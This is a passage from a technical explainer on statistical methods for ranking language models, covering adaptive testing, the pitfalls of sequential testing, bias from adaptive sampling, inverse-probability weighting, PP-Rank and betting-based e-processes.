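They also assume that the score varies around μ with variance kμ(1−μ), where k measures how noisy the scoring is. They then treat the information from the item as μ(1−μ)/k, which is highest when the expected score is 0.5. An item with an expected score of 0.9 provides only 36% as much. The ranking procedure works as follows:

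1. Give every system a few items and estimate its ability.
2. Rank the systems and find neighbours whose order is not yet certain at the 95% level.
3. Among the systems in those pairs, choose the one with the largest value of SE²/((n+1)c), where SE is the standard error of its ability, n is the number of items it has answered and c is its cost per item.
4. Give it the most informative unused item for its estimated ability.
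5. Repeat until every pair of neighbours is certain or the budget runs out, and report the remaining pairs as ties.

The third step favours cheap systems, because testing either member of a pair helps to separate them.

Balkır and colleagues tested the procedure on nine combinations of data set and scoring method, with a budget of about 20 items per system. They used most of their 21 language models to estimate the items' difficulty and ranked the rest. Kendall's τ measures how closely the resulting ranking agrees with the one from the full benchmark, from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for the same order.

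| Choice of items | New systems, four at a time | Three systems from unfamiliar model families |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Fixed set of the most informative items | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Random | 0.62 | 0.58 |

Of the six pairs that four systems form, adaptive testing put an average of 0.75 in the wrong order, compared with 0.87 for the fixed set and 1.14 for random items. On familiar families, the fixed set was slightly worse than adaptive testing on average, although each did better on four of the nine combinations. The fixed set was less reliable on unfamiliar families, and on one data set of factual questions it ranked the three systems in roughly the reverse of the correct order.

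The procedure used only 2% of the items, but that figure excludes the cost of running other systems on the whole benchmark to estimate item difficulties. Balkır and colleagues calculate that an evaluator recovers this cost after about 70 evaluations. A large leaderboard could reach that number, but a laboratory comparing five systems on a new benchmark would spend more than it saved.

When the procedure put a pair of systems in order, the order was right 99% of the time. But it ordered only half the pairs and called the rest ties, while the full benchmark left about a quarter tied. The 95% confidence threshold applies to each pair of neighbours separately, so Balkır and colleagues estimate that with five equally good systems, the chance of at least one false ordering would be about 18%. They warn that correcting for this could cancel much of the saving.

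### Choosing the pair and the prompt together

*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that chooses both which systems to compare and which prompts to use. A sorting algorithm selects each pair of systems. Merge sort, for example, needs at most 69 of the 190 possible comparisons to order 20 systems. For each pair, the method keeps choosing prompts and collecting human votes until a sequential test identifies a winner.

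The method favours prompts that are likely to produce a clear preference. When it looks for evidence that one system is better, the ideal probability of choosing prompt x is proportional to

$$p(x)\left(\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}\right)^{\pi(x)}$$

Here p(x) is the prompt's weight in the intended mix, ν is the leading system's estimated overall win rate, and π(x) is the probability that this system wins on prompt x. If two prompts have equal weight and the leading system wins 90% of the time on the first and 60% on the second, its overall win rate is 75%. The rule then picks the first prompt 58% of the time and the second 42%, and the test weights each vote to correct for this imbalance.

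In practice, a language model predicts π(x). A poor prediction wastes votes, but it doesn't raise the limit on the error rate, because the weights depend only on the probabilities the method actually used.

Across several data sets, the whole method produced accurate rankings with about 7–22% of the full evaluation budget. Prompt selection alone may contribute little when prompts are fairly similar. In the two-prompt example, even perfect predictions would reduce the expected number of votes only from about 23 to 21 at a 5% error level, by the leading term of the formula that Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues derive. Close pairs still need many votes, about 15,000 by the same formula when the true win rate is 51% on every prompt. Sorting also requires a consistent order, so a cycle such as the one among A, B and E would make the result depend on which pairs the algorithm compared.

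Visitors write the prompts on a live site, so the operator can't choose them but can read each one before deciding which systems should answer it. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) develops a rule for making this decision and tests it on recorded comparisons. If the records contain no vote for the chosen pair on a prompt, the test discards the prompt and draws another. This can change the mix of prompts, so the savings on a live site may differ from those measured in the test.

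## What adaptive sampling does to an ordinary test

An ordinary significance test can go wrong in three ways when earlier results determine what to evaluate next or when to stop. Checking results repeatedly makes a false positive more likely. Giving more data to promising systems distorts their scores. On a battle leaderboard, changing how often each pair of systems is compared can also change the ranking that the votes estimate.

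People often treat these as one problem, but a repair for one may do nothing for the others.

### Repeated looks

Suppose two systems have the same true score, and an evaluator tests the gap between them after every new result, planning to stop at the first p-value below 5%. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 how often this produces a false positive. The table gives their figures as Ludbrook (2003) reports them in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*.

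| Results so far, with a test after each | False positives, bell-curve scores | False positives, win-or-lose votes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.4% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 10.7% |
| 50 | 32.0% | 17.1% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 22.7% |

Votes look safer mainly because a handful of them can't be significant. Even a 5–0 start has a p-value of 6%.

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) repeats the exercise for a trial with two groups of pupils. Of 20,000 simulated trials, each with 100 looks from 10 pupils per group up to 1,000, 37.6% gave a false positive. The rate was already 19.5% after ten looks. These figures almost match those from 1969, although each look added ten pupils per group instead of a single result. The false positive rate depends on how much the sample grows between looks in proportion to its size.

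If the sample doubles, half the data behind the new z-score is old, so the old and new z-scores tend to agree. If it grows a hundredfold, the old data account for 1% of the new z-score's variance, and the evaluator gets almost a fresh 5% chance of a false positive. Someone who can keep sampling forever gets unlimited chances like this, so a false positive is eventually certain, as *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains.

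Adding a sample-size check to the stopping rule doesn't help much. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on website experiments, examines a user who stops only when the p-value is below 5% and a standard sample-size calculation shows there is enough data. With 10,000 observations, the error rate was still more than twice the intended 5%. The check is weak because the calculation uses the observed effect, which tends to be exaggerated when the p-value is low.

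The same exaggeration affects the published scores. If the true gap between two systems is zero but the measured gap is significant when the evaluator stops, the reported gap is at least 1.96 standard errors.

When a trial has a fixed schedule of looks at the data, medical researchers can correct for repeated testing by using a stricter significance threshold at each look. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes McPherson's calculation that testing at 1.07% on each of ten looks keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%. A Bonferroni correction would require 0.5%, because it doesn't account for the overlap in data between successive looks. But researchers must set the number and timing of the looks in advance, whereas readers of a public leaderboard can look at any time.

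Given a prior and the data, the probability that A is better than B is the same whether or not the evaluator planned to stop there, so a Bayesian analyst might object that the reasons for stopping are irrelevant. But that probability puts no limit on how often an evaluator who stops when the results look convincing will declare a difference between two tied systems.

### Why correcting for many pairs does not help

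In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo measured how repeated looks affect a whole ranking. They simulated six systems answering 2,000 shared items and recomputed every system's rank set at 200 equally spaced looks. The rank sets came from paired tests of all 30 ordered pairs, with Holm's correction applied. They counted a run as wrong if any look produced a false comparison.

| True scores | Looks | Wrong runs, exact McNemar test | Wrong runs, paired z-test |
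|---|---|---|---|
| All six tied | 1 | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| All six tied | 200 | 30% | 51% |
| Two tied pairs, two other systems | 200 | 9.7% | 18% |
| No exact ties, some gaps of 0.4 points | 200 | 4.6% | 11.7% |

Holm's correction controlled the family-wise error rate with one planned look. It failed with 200 looks because it accounts for only 30 tests, while the evaluator runs 6,000. Other corrections across pairs, such as Bonferroni's or Romano and Wolf's, would fail for the same reason, since they also cover only one look.

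The z-test probably did worse than McNemar's test because of the earliest looks. The first came after only ten items. If A alone solves five of those and the systems agree on the rest, the z-score is about 3, which passes Holm's strictest cutoff of 2.94. But the exact p-value is 3%, far above the required 0.17%.

Errors were less frequent on real data. Khosravi and Huo also monitored the 20 highest-scoring systems on six Open LLM Leaderboard benchmarks, drawing 50 random item orders for each benchmark. The Holm rank sets were wrong in at most 4% of the orders, excluding one benchmark whose partial-credit scores don't suit McNemar's test. Most of the true gaps between these systems were not zero. The aim was also to recover the ranking on the full benchmark, for which ordinary tests become too cautious as the unanswered items run out. The 51% figure therefore reflects the risk when systems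 are tied, and the error rate on a real leaderboard will depend on how many of its systems are nearly tied.

### Averages that are too low

An evaluator who runs just one test, at a planned time, can still be misled if earlier results decided which systems got more data. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) gives an example small enough to work out by hand. Two systems, A and B, attempt one item each. A third item then goes to whichever did better, or to A if they tied.

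Suppose both systems have a 50% chance of solving any item. The four possible starts are equally likely, and the table gives the average final score after each.

| First two results | Third item goes to | A's final score, on average | B's final score, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | A | 75% | 100% |
| Only A right | A | 75% | 0% |
| Only B right | B | 0% | 75% |
| Both wrong | A | 25% | 0% |
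| Average of all four | | 43.75% | 43.75% |

Both averages are more than six points below the true 50%. A system with a lucky start tends to get another item, which pulls its score back towards 50%, but one with an unlucky start is less likely to get another, so its score stays low.

Nie and colleagues prove that no system's average is too high in expectation under any rule that meets two conditions:

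- If the rule would choose a system with a given average, it would also choose that system with a higher one, other things being equal.
- When the rule doesn't choose a system, that system's results have no effect on which of the others it chooses.

Many standard bandit algorithms meet both conditions. With only two systems, the first condition is enough. The averages are unbiased only if a system's own results don't affect how much data it gets.

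This downward bias occurs alongside the winner's curse, which makes the top score too high. In the three-item example, each system's score averages 43.75%, but the higher of the two final scores averages 68.75%. A developer checking one system chosen in advance will usually see a score that is too low, while a reader who looks up the leader may see one that is too high.

The bias varies between systems. In simulations by Nie and colleagues, a good bandit algorithm soon collected so much data on the best system that the bias in that system's average nearly disappeared. The weaker systems were evaluated only a few more times, so their averages stayed too low. A leaderboard run this way would tend to exaggerate the leader's advantage.

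If an operator instead gives extra evaluations to systems that look weak, then by the same argument in reverse, their averages will tend to be too high. Chatbot Arena's 2024 rule favours pairs with few votes and pairs with win rates near 50%. It doesn't fit either pattern neatly, so the theorem doesn't determine the direction of any bias.

### Gaps that do not follow a bell curve

Biased averages don't always invalidate a test. Suppose A and B both have 80% accuracy, with independent errors. Each answers 100 items, and whichever is ahead answers 400 more. Both final scores are 0.9 percentage points too low on average, yet an ordinary test of the difference still gives a false positive only 5% of the time. This is because the items always split 500 to 100 and each system is equally likely to get the 500, so the distortion cancels by symmetry.

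Under a different rule, the system behind also gets 400 more items unless it trails by more than seven points. This cutoff saves money on a system that seems clearly worse, but it also partly preserves large leads that are due to chance, because the trailing system never gets the data that would correct its score. The false-positive rate rises to about 7%, even though the evaluator tests only once.

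With adaptive sampling, the amount of data depends on the size of the early lead. *Inference for Batched Bandits* (Zhang, Janson and Murphy, 2020) studies the general problem, using a bandit that collects data in batches and updates its choices between them. The usual z-score for the gap between two arms follows a bell curve if, as the batches grow, each arm's share of the data settles on a value that was predictable before the experiment began.

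That happens when one arm is truly better and the algorithm always keeps some minimum chance of choosing each arm, but not when the arms are tied. With tied arms, a chance lead stays just as large relative to the noise even as batches grow, so the algorithm still reacts to it. Which arm gets most of the later data can therefore differ between identical experiments.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the z-score then does not follow a bell curve under Thompson sampling, a popular algorithm that chooses each arm with its current probability of being the best. In their simulations, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true gap less than 95% of the time. They also note that the bootstrap needs much the same stability as the bell-curve approximation, so resampling the data does not fix the problem.

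Exact ties are rare in practice, but a true gap that is small compared with the noise affects the algorithm in almost the same way. Pairs with such small gaps are also the ones for which a leaderboard most needs a test.

### A ranking that depends on which pairs meet

More votes eventually reduce the damage from an unlucky start, as long as every system keeps getting some. The next fault arises when voters' preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, and it can remain no matter how many votes people cast.

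Suppose A beats B in 60% of battles, A beats C in 60%, and B beats C in 90%. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce all three win rates, so the fitted scores depend on how the votes are divided among the pairs.

| | Equal votes for each pair | 90% of votes on A against B, 5% on each other pair |
|---|---|---|
| A's score | 1.03 | 1.29 |
| B's score | 1.17 | 0.93 |
| C's score | 0 | 0 |
| First place | B | A |
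| Fitted chance that A beats B | 46% | 59% |

With equal votes, B comes first because its average win rate of 65% is higher than A's 60%. When almost all votes are between A and B, the model has to match their direct result closely, so A comes first.

A less extreme mix also changes the order. A overtakes B once their direct battles make up more than 43% of the votes. Under equal sampling they make up 33%, and an operator could easily push that above 43% by showing visitors the two leading systems more often.

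An ordinary test does not protect against this reversal. With 10,000 votes, the z-score is about 5 for B's lead under equal sampling and about 17 for A's lead under the uneven mix. Both results are highly significant, and more votes only make them more so. The test correctly rules out chance as the reason for each lead, but the leads measure different quantities because the sampling mixes differ.

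In this example, people could reasonably disagree about whether A or B is better. Uneven sampling can also reverse an order that is beyond dispute, as Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) point out in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*. Suppose four systems have these win rates, with each cell giving the percentage of battles the row system wins against the column system:

| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 60 | 90 |
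| B | – | 58 | 88 |
| C | – | – | 55 |

A beats B and does better than B against both C and D. With equal votes for every pair, the model would put A first. But if people vote only on A against C, C against D, and B against D, the model puts B far ahead. The odds are 1.5 for A over C and 1.22 for C over D, which multiply to 1.83 for A over D. The odds for B over D are 7.33, four times as high, so the model implies that B would beat A in 80% of battles. The fitted scores match all three observed win rates exactly, so the operator could not detect the error from the data.

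Whether this matters on a real leaderboard depends on how far voters depart from the model. Tang and colleagues tested the model on about 1.5 million Chatbot Arena battles among 129 systems and rejected it (p = 0.001), but with so many battles even a small departure is detectable. A separate win rate for every pair predicted the next vote slightly worse than simple Elo ratings did (average error 0.662 against 0.661), which suggests the departures are modest overall. They are unlikely to move a weak system to the top, but they could change the order of systems only a few rating points apart.

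A fixed plan with unequal numbers of votes has the same problem. Adaptive sampling makes it harder to control, because early votes affect the later mix of pairs. The ranking that the votes estimate can then drift during the evaluation, even if no system or voter changes. To prevent this, Sargent and colleagues weight the votes so that they always estimate the ranking for an equal mix of pairs.

If the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, the mix of opponents affects only the precision of the scores. Shared-item scores have a similar weakness if the evaluator gives harder items to stronger systems, as in adaptive testing, and then compares raw averages.

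### Which repair addresses which fault

The table matches the main repairs to the faults they correct.

| Repair | Repeated looks | Unequal data for promising systems | Ranking that depends on the mix of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction across pairs, such as Holm's | No | No | No |
| Stricter cutoffs for scheduled looks | Yes, if the evaluator keeps to the schedule | No | No |
| A separate z-score for each batch | No | Yes, with large batches | No |
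| Inverse-probability weighting, which counts rarely chosen comparisons more heavily | No | Removes the bias, but a test needs further conditions | Yes |
| E-processes, which measure evidence continuously | Yes | Yes | Only for suitable hypotheses |

Zhang and colleagues propose computing a separate z-score for each batch. The sampling probabilities stay fixed within a batch, so each z-score is approximately normal, and the analyst can combine the scores at the end. The method works only if every batch contains enough data on both systems, so the operator can't completely stop sampling either one.

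For e-processes, the entry in the last column depends on which hypothesis the evaluator tests. The mix of pairs doesn't change the meaning of the hypothesis that A wins at least half its direct battles against B, but it can change the meaning of the hypothesis that A has the higher Bradley–Terry score, unless the evaluator fixes how much each pair counts and weights the votes accordingly.

A leaderboard with many systems still needs a correction for testing many pairs, in addition to these repairs. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *AnyRank*, which ranks control programs for robots, warn that step-down corrections such as Holm's can lose their guarantee if interim rejections also guide the sampling. To avoid this, they use p-values that stay valid at every point during sampling. They choose which program to test next with a working copy of the correction, then run the formal correction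 once on the final data, with settings fixed before the first trial.

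## Correcting by the probability of each comparison

An operator who knows how likely each comparison was to be chosen can correct much of the error that adaptive sampling introduces. Inverse-probability weighting divides each vote by the probability that the sampling rule would choose its pair. A vote on a pair that had a 50% chance of being chosen counts as two votes, and a vote on a pair that had a 5% chance counts as 20.

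### Restoring a fixed target

In an earlier example, A beat B in 60% of battles, A beat C in 60%, and B beat C in 90%. The Bradley–Terry scores put B first when every pair had the same number of votes, but A first when 90% of the votes compared A with B. The table shows the result of applying the weights to 10,000 votes with that uneven mix.

| Pair | Votes | Probability | Weight per vote | Weighted total |
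|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 9,000 | 90% | 1.11 | 10,000 |
| A and C | 500 | 5% | 20 | 10,000 |
| B and C | 500 | 5% | 20 | 10,000 |

Every pair now has the same total weight, so the fitted scores match those from equal sampling, with B ahead of A by 0.15. An operator who prefers a different fixed mix of pairs can multiply each weight by the pair's share in that mix.

Weighting also removes the bias in a single system's average. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) attributes this bias to dividing by the number of results the system received, which depends on how lucky its earlier results were. The weighted average instead divides by the total number of rounds, which luck doesn't affect.

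Guo and Xu (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*, prove the general result one round at a time. Given the past and the current prompt, the rule chooses a pair with probability π and the vote is weighted by 1/π, so the pair's average weight is 1. The rule chooses the pair before the vote is cast, so the weight and the vote are independent. This means each weighted term has an average error of zero at the true scores, whatever the rule learned earlier. Without the weights, each term's average still depends on π, so the answer depends on the sampling rule.

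This correction works only if the sampling rule chooses partly at random. If the leading system always gets the next item, the other system has zero probability of being chosen, and no weight can make up for its missing results. LUCB and Track-and-Stop also choose without randomness, so an operator who wants to weight their data must add some randomness to the rule before collecting it.

### A few votes carry most of the error

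The correction reduces precision, because the 1,000 votes on battles with C together now count for twice as much as the other 9,000. The next table gives the standard error of B's lead over A for three ways of dividing 10,000 votes.

| Share of votes on each pair with C | Standard error of B's lead | z | Variance due to battles with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.030 | 4.9 | 26% |
| 5% | 0.042 | 3.5 | 86% |
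| 0.5% | 0.124 | 1.2 | 99% |

If each pair has a 5% probability of being compared, 10,000 votes give about as much precision as 5,000 equally divided ones. At 0.5%, the lead is no longer significant, and collecting more votes on A against B would barely help.

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments*, derive the exact variance for the simpler case of one system's average score. If the rule chooses the system with probability e, an item with score Y contributes in proportion to

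$$\left(E\left[\frac{1}{e}\right]-1\right)Y^2$$

The contribution is 19 times as large at a probability of 5% as at 50%. The formula averages 1/e, where e is the probability of the comparison, over everything the rule might have done, so the average is higher for rules whose probabilities vary widely. A constant probability of 50% gives an average of 2, while a rule that ends up at 99% in half of all experiments and at 1% in the other half gives 50.5.

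### When the estimate follows a bell curve

Confidence intervals require an unbiased estimate with a known variance and errors that follow a bell curve. The usual central limit theorem guarantees the bell curve for averages of independent results, but adaptively collected results are not independent. A version of the theorem for martingales covers sequences in which each new error averages zero given everything before it, and the weights ensure that this condition holds.

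Bibaut and Kallus (2024), in *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments*, explain that almost all such theorems have two further conditions. No single term may noticeably affect the total, and the total variance must settle on an amount that doesn't depend on the early results.

For a leaderboard, the first condition means that every comparison needs a minimum probability of being chosen, because a vote on a comparison with a one-in-a-million chance would be weighted by a million. This minimum can be constant or fall as votes accumulate. Li and Zhao show that for bounded scores, it is enough for the minimum to fall more slowly than one over the square root of the number of rounds. After a million rounds, one over the square root is 0.1%, so the lowest probability should still be well above that.

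The variance condition is harder to meet. Hadad and colleagues illustrate the problem with two equally good arms. Each has a 50% chance of selection in the first half of an experiment, and the arm that is ahead at halfway has a 90% chance in the second half. If the first arm is ahead at halfway, its later results have weights of 1.1. If it is behind, they have weights of 10, and the random error from the second half has nine times the variance it would have if the arm were ahead. The two cases are equally likely however long the experiment lasts, so the estimate follows a mixture of a narrow and a wide distribution. In this mild example, dividing by the estimated standard error removes most of the problem. In separate simulations with tied arms and a more aggressive algorithm, the distribution of the result was far from a bell curve.

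Weighting can make matters worse. Bibaut and Kallus consider a rule that explores for a short fixed period and then favours whichever of two equally good arms is ahead. In a long experiment, an arm's ordinary average is still approximately normal, because it divides by the number of results the arm actually received, but the weighted average is not. If exploration lasts for half the experiment, neither average is approximately normal.

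A floor on the probabilities doesn't guarantee that the weighted estimate will follow a bell curve. Guo and Xu ran LinUCB, a bandit algorithm that predicts rewards with a linear formula, 2,500 times on a problem where the formula was wrong, keeping every probability at 1% or more. The probabilities settled near one value in some runs and near a different value in others, and the weighted estimate did not follow a bell curve.

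Their remedy is a smooth sampling rule. Probabilities converge if they depend on estimates that converge, and if a tiny change in those estimates changes the probabilities only slightly. A rule that samples from the current top five fails the second condition when the fifth and sixth systems are tied, because the slightest change moves one of them in or out. A rule that gradually lowers a system's probability as its score falls avoids this problem. Li and Zhao offer another solution for rules with a constant floor, which is to base the probabilities only on recent results so that early luck stops affecting them.

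### Chatbot Arena's 2024 estimator

In their 2024 method, Chiang and colleagues estimate a pair's win rate by weighting the votes. They divide each vote by the probability of choosing that pair in that round, then average over all rounds. They state both conditions, that the probabilities have a floor and that they converge.

The proposed sampling rule has no explicit minimum for the probability of picking a pair, and as published it can set that probability to zero. If the first-listed system of a pair wins all the early votes, the estimated variance for that pair is zero, so the rule never picks the pair again.

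Apart from this, each pair's share of the votes probably settles, because the rule keeps moving votes towards pairs that have few. If each pair's variance is p(1−p), where p is the rate at which one system beats the other, its long-run share is proportional to the fifth root of that variance. A pair in which one system wins 99% of the time would still get about half as many votes as an evenly matched pair.

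The method for Bradley–Terry scores fits the conditions less well. Its formula divides by one fixed probability for each pair instead of the probability at the time of each vote. This is correct only if the probabilities never change. An analyst could use each pair's overall share of the votes as the fixed value. Every pair would then count equally, which restores the target, but each win rate would again be an ordinary average, with the bias that adaptive sampling causes. The standard errors also rely on a theory for independent votes.

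Outsiders could check how much this matters on the current site if Arena published the selection probability alongside each vote.

### Weights that steady the variance

Hadad and colleagues drop the requirement that the probabilities settle. Their estimator for one arm is

$$\hat Q=\frac{\sum_t h_t\,\Gamma_t}{\sum_t h_t},\qquad \Gamma_t=\hat m_t+\frac{\mathbb 1\{\text{arm chosen}\}}{e_t}\,(Y_t-\hat m_t)$$

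Here m̂ is a guess at the arm's average based on earlier results. Every round starts from this guess and adds a weighted correction if the rule chooses the arm. The corrections cancel the guess's error on average, so a bad guess doesn't bias Γ. The variance is lower when the guess is good, because the large weights then multiply a smaller difference between the result and the guess.

The extra weight h controls how much each round counts. The simplest choice is the square root of the arm's probability e. Inverse-probability weighting makes a round's variance proportional to 1/e, and multiplying by √e cancels this, so every round contributes the same variance whatever probability the rule assigned. In the two-stage example, the second-half weights fall from 10 to 3.2 for an arm that is behind and from 1.1 to 1.05 for one that is ahead.

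The divisor is random again, so the estimate has a small bias that disappears in large samples. Square-root weights also don't give the narrowest intervals, so Hadad and colleagues propose a second scheme that further reduces the influence of very unlikely observations.

In tests of both schemes on three arms, the floor fell to about one in 10,000 by the end of 100,000 rounds. The intervals had roughly the right coverage, even when the worst arm had only about 50 results. With ordinary averages, coverage was much too low when the arms were tied or nearly tied.

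This method suits separate averages better than Bradley–Terry scores. Multiplying each vote by the square root of its pair's probability would again give frequently sampled pairs more influence and change what the scores estimate. An analyst could instead estimate each pair's win rate separately and fit the scores to those estimates, weighting them equally. If the sampling probabilities depend on the prompt, the square roots would also change the mix of prompts.

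Guo and Xu's 2026 version of *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* relaxes the conditions differently, by letting each arm's probability shrink at its own rate. The table compares the main results.

| Result | Lowest probability allowed | Must the probabilities settle? |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and Xu, 2025 version | Constant floor | Yes |
| Guo and Xu, 2026 version | May shrink at a different rate for each arm | Yes, after allowing for those rates |
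| Li and Zhao | May shrink more slowly than 1/√T | Yes, or depend only on recent results |
| Hadad and colleagues | May shrink more slowly than 1/T | No |

### PP-Rank: a judge corrected by human votes

The guess m̂ in the formula above comes from a system's own past results. PP-Rank, which Sargent and colleagues propose for leaderboards, instead uses a language model judge to predict how people would vote on each prompt.

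The judge is cheap enough to run on many prompts that no person has rated. Suppose it predicts that A beats B on 70% of 30,000 such prompts. On the prompts that people did rate, it predicted 68% on average, but A won only 58% of the votes. The judge overrates A by about 10 points, so subtracting 10 from 70 gives a corrected estimate of 60%. This subtraction cancels the judge's bias because the bias affects both sets of prompts equally.

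PP-Rank applies this idea to all the scores at once. It starts from a function g, which is the vote minus the win probability that the Bradley–Terry model predicts, added to the first system's account and subtracted from the second's. With human votes alone, the method would choose the scores at which the weighted accounts balance. With the judge, it solves

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_a \lambda_a\, g(\tilde X_i,a,f_a)+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{\pi_t(A_t)}\Big[g(X_t,A_t,Y_t)-\lambda_{A_t}\,g(X_t,A_t,f_{A_t})\Big]=0$$

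The first sum uses the judge's predictions f for every pair a on the N unrated prompts. The second uses the T human votes Y to correct those predictions, dividing each correction by the probability π of selecting the pair that people saw.

The number λ sets how much the method relies on the judge, and at zero it uses only the human votes. PP-Rank estimates the value that minimises the total variance of the scores, so in large samples a useless judge does not increase that total. A moderately good judge reduces variance only modestly. For a single pair with plentiful unrated prompts, predictions that correlate at 0.5 with the votes reduce it by at most 25%.

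Sargent and colleagues prove that the scores are approximately normal if the probability of each comparison converges and stays above a fixed positive constant, and if the operator picks each pair before knowing the vote. The result doesn't require the Bradley–Terry model to be correct, because the scores estimate the model's best fit to data in which every pair is equally common. PP-Rank then uses the scores to build simultaneous confidence sets for the ranks, much as Mogstad and colleagues do.

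### How much the judge and the sampling rule help

The main experiment ranked ten language models using their answers to prompts from a public data set. It combined ten language-model judges into one. Each trial had 10,000 battles and 30,000 prompts that only the judge rated. The first test measured how often the method correctly certified the best system and ruled out the other nine.

| Sampling | Data used | Best system correctly certified |
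|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Weighted votes | 38% |
| Adaptive | Weighted votes | 52% |
| Adaptive | Weighted votes and judge | 74% |

The adaptive rule used 90% of its battles on pairs that included a system not yet confirmed in or ruled out of first place, and chose the remaining pairs at random. Each result is a percentage of 200 trials, with a standard error of up to 3.5 points, so both improvements are too large to be due to chance.

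A separate reward model, trained to score answers, supplied the "human" votes. Language-model judges may agree with another model more than with people, so the rise from 52% to 74% could be smaller on a real site. The rise from 38% to 52% doesn't depend on the judge.

In a second test, Sargent and colleagues reduced the share of random battles and gave the rest to systems near the top. With weights, nominal 90% intervals for the win rates had close to 90% coverage at every share tested, with or without the judge. Coverage fell along with the share of random battles when the weights were left out. The next table gives the lowest coverage for any of the 45 gaps between systems' scores when only 10% of battles were random.

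| Rule for the other 90% of battles | Votes, no weights | Votes and judge, no weights | Weighted votes | PP-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs from the current top five | 40% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Pairs with close scores | 50% | 0% | 87% | 88% |
| Chatbot Arena's 2024 rule | 88% | 86% | 88% | 87% |
| Extra battles for the top 30% | 72% | 17% | 88% | 88% |

The weighted methods' lowest coverage, 87–88%, is about what chance would produce, since with 1,000 trials the lowest of 45 estimates would be around 88% even if every interval had exactly 90% coverage. Omitting the weights does little harm under the 2024 rule because that rule samples almost uniformly. The judge without weights does worst, probably because the votes then correct the judge's bias mainly on the most popular pairs. Using the judge with no human votes gave 0% coverage under every rule.

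Under the top-five rule, adding the judge made the score intervals 19% narrower than with weighted votes alone. Narrowing them that much without the judge would take about 50% more votes. The average rank set shrank less, from 2.07 ranks to 1.87.

### Why random sampling has to continue

An accurate judge lets the operator explore less. Sargent and colleagues lower the floor until PP-Rank's worst-case variance matches that of weighted votes at the original floor. They tested this on four simulated systems with real prices between $0.07 and $40 per million tokens, using a rule that favored the two cheapest. Lowering the floor cut the cost by 53% when the judge's predictions equaled the true preference probabilities, by 41% when their correlation with those probabilities was 0.95, and by only 14% when it was 0.71.

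The floor can't fall to zero unless the judge is perfect, meaning that it predicts every individual vote. People's votes are too noisy for that. Sargent and colleagues prove that if a pair's probability shrinks to zero, no well-behaved estimator of its win rate can have an error that shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√T, even with a judge. ("Well-behaved" excludes estimators that react erratically to tiny changes in voters' preferences.)

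The reason is that only votes on a pair can show how people judge it, and a bandit that samples the pair less and less often collects very few. If the number of votes on a pair grows like the logarithm of the total, the pair has about 14 votes after a million battles, and the standard error of its win rate is still around 13 percentage points. The theorem allows the estimate to improve more slowly, which is also a drawback of the shrinking probabilities in Guo and Xu's 2026 version.

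A bandit that stops sampling very weak systems can leave the order at the top unsettled, even though a few votes may be enough to show that those systems are worse than the leader. In the example with A, B and C, whether A or B ranks first depends on how well each does against C. An operator who stops showing C can tell which of A and B wins head to head, but not which ranks first when all pairs are weighted equally.

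This takes many more votes on a large leaderboard. Ten systems form 45 pairs, so 10% random sampling gave each pair at least about 22 of the experiment's 10,000 votes. Arena's text leaderboard has 90,951 pairs, so 10% of its 9.2 million votes would give each pair only about ten. Sargent and colleagues did not test a leaderboard near this size. Ranking fewer systems, or choosing a fixed mix that favours close opponents, would make the weights more manageable.

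### One reading at a planned time

The intervals from all these weighted estimates are approximate and become accurate only as votes accumulate. They are also valid only at a time fixed in advance. In the experiment on finding the best system, the sampling rule recomputed the rank sets after every battle, but the final certification always used all 10,000 votes. An operator who stopped as soon as one system was certified best would be testing up to 10,000 times with a cutoff meant for one test.

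## Evidence that can be read at any time

An operator who wants to stop sampling as soon as one system is clearly ahead needs a measure of evidence that stays valid however often they check it, such as an e-process. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues explain e-processes through a betting game in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, no bet makes money on average, so the gambler is unlikely ever to get rich. A large fortune is therefore evidence against the null hypothesis.

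### A bet that A is better than B

Suppose A and B answer the same randomly drawn items, and the null hypothesis is that A is no better than B. Before each item, a gambler bets half their current wealth that A will score higher. Their wealth grows by half if only A solves the item, falls by half if only B does, and stays the same otherwise.

| Item | Result | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only A right | 1.5 | 1.50 |
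| 2 | Both right | 1 | 1.50 |
| 3 | Only A right | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 4 | Only B right | 0.5 | 1.13 |
| 5 | Only A right | 1.5 | 1.69 |
| 6 | Both wrong | 1 | 1.69 |

At an error level of 5%, the evaluator declares A better when the wealth reaches 1/0.05 = 20. If A alone solved the next seven items, the wealth would reach 28.8, and A would have won 10 of the 11 disagreements.

The threshold of 20 comes from Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. For a stake λ, the proof takes five steps:

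1. The expected factor on each item is 1 + λ × (A's true score − B's true score). If A is no better than B, this is at most one.
2. The gambler's expected wealth therefore never rises. It starts at one, so it is at most one after any number of items.
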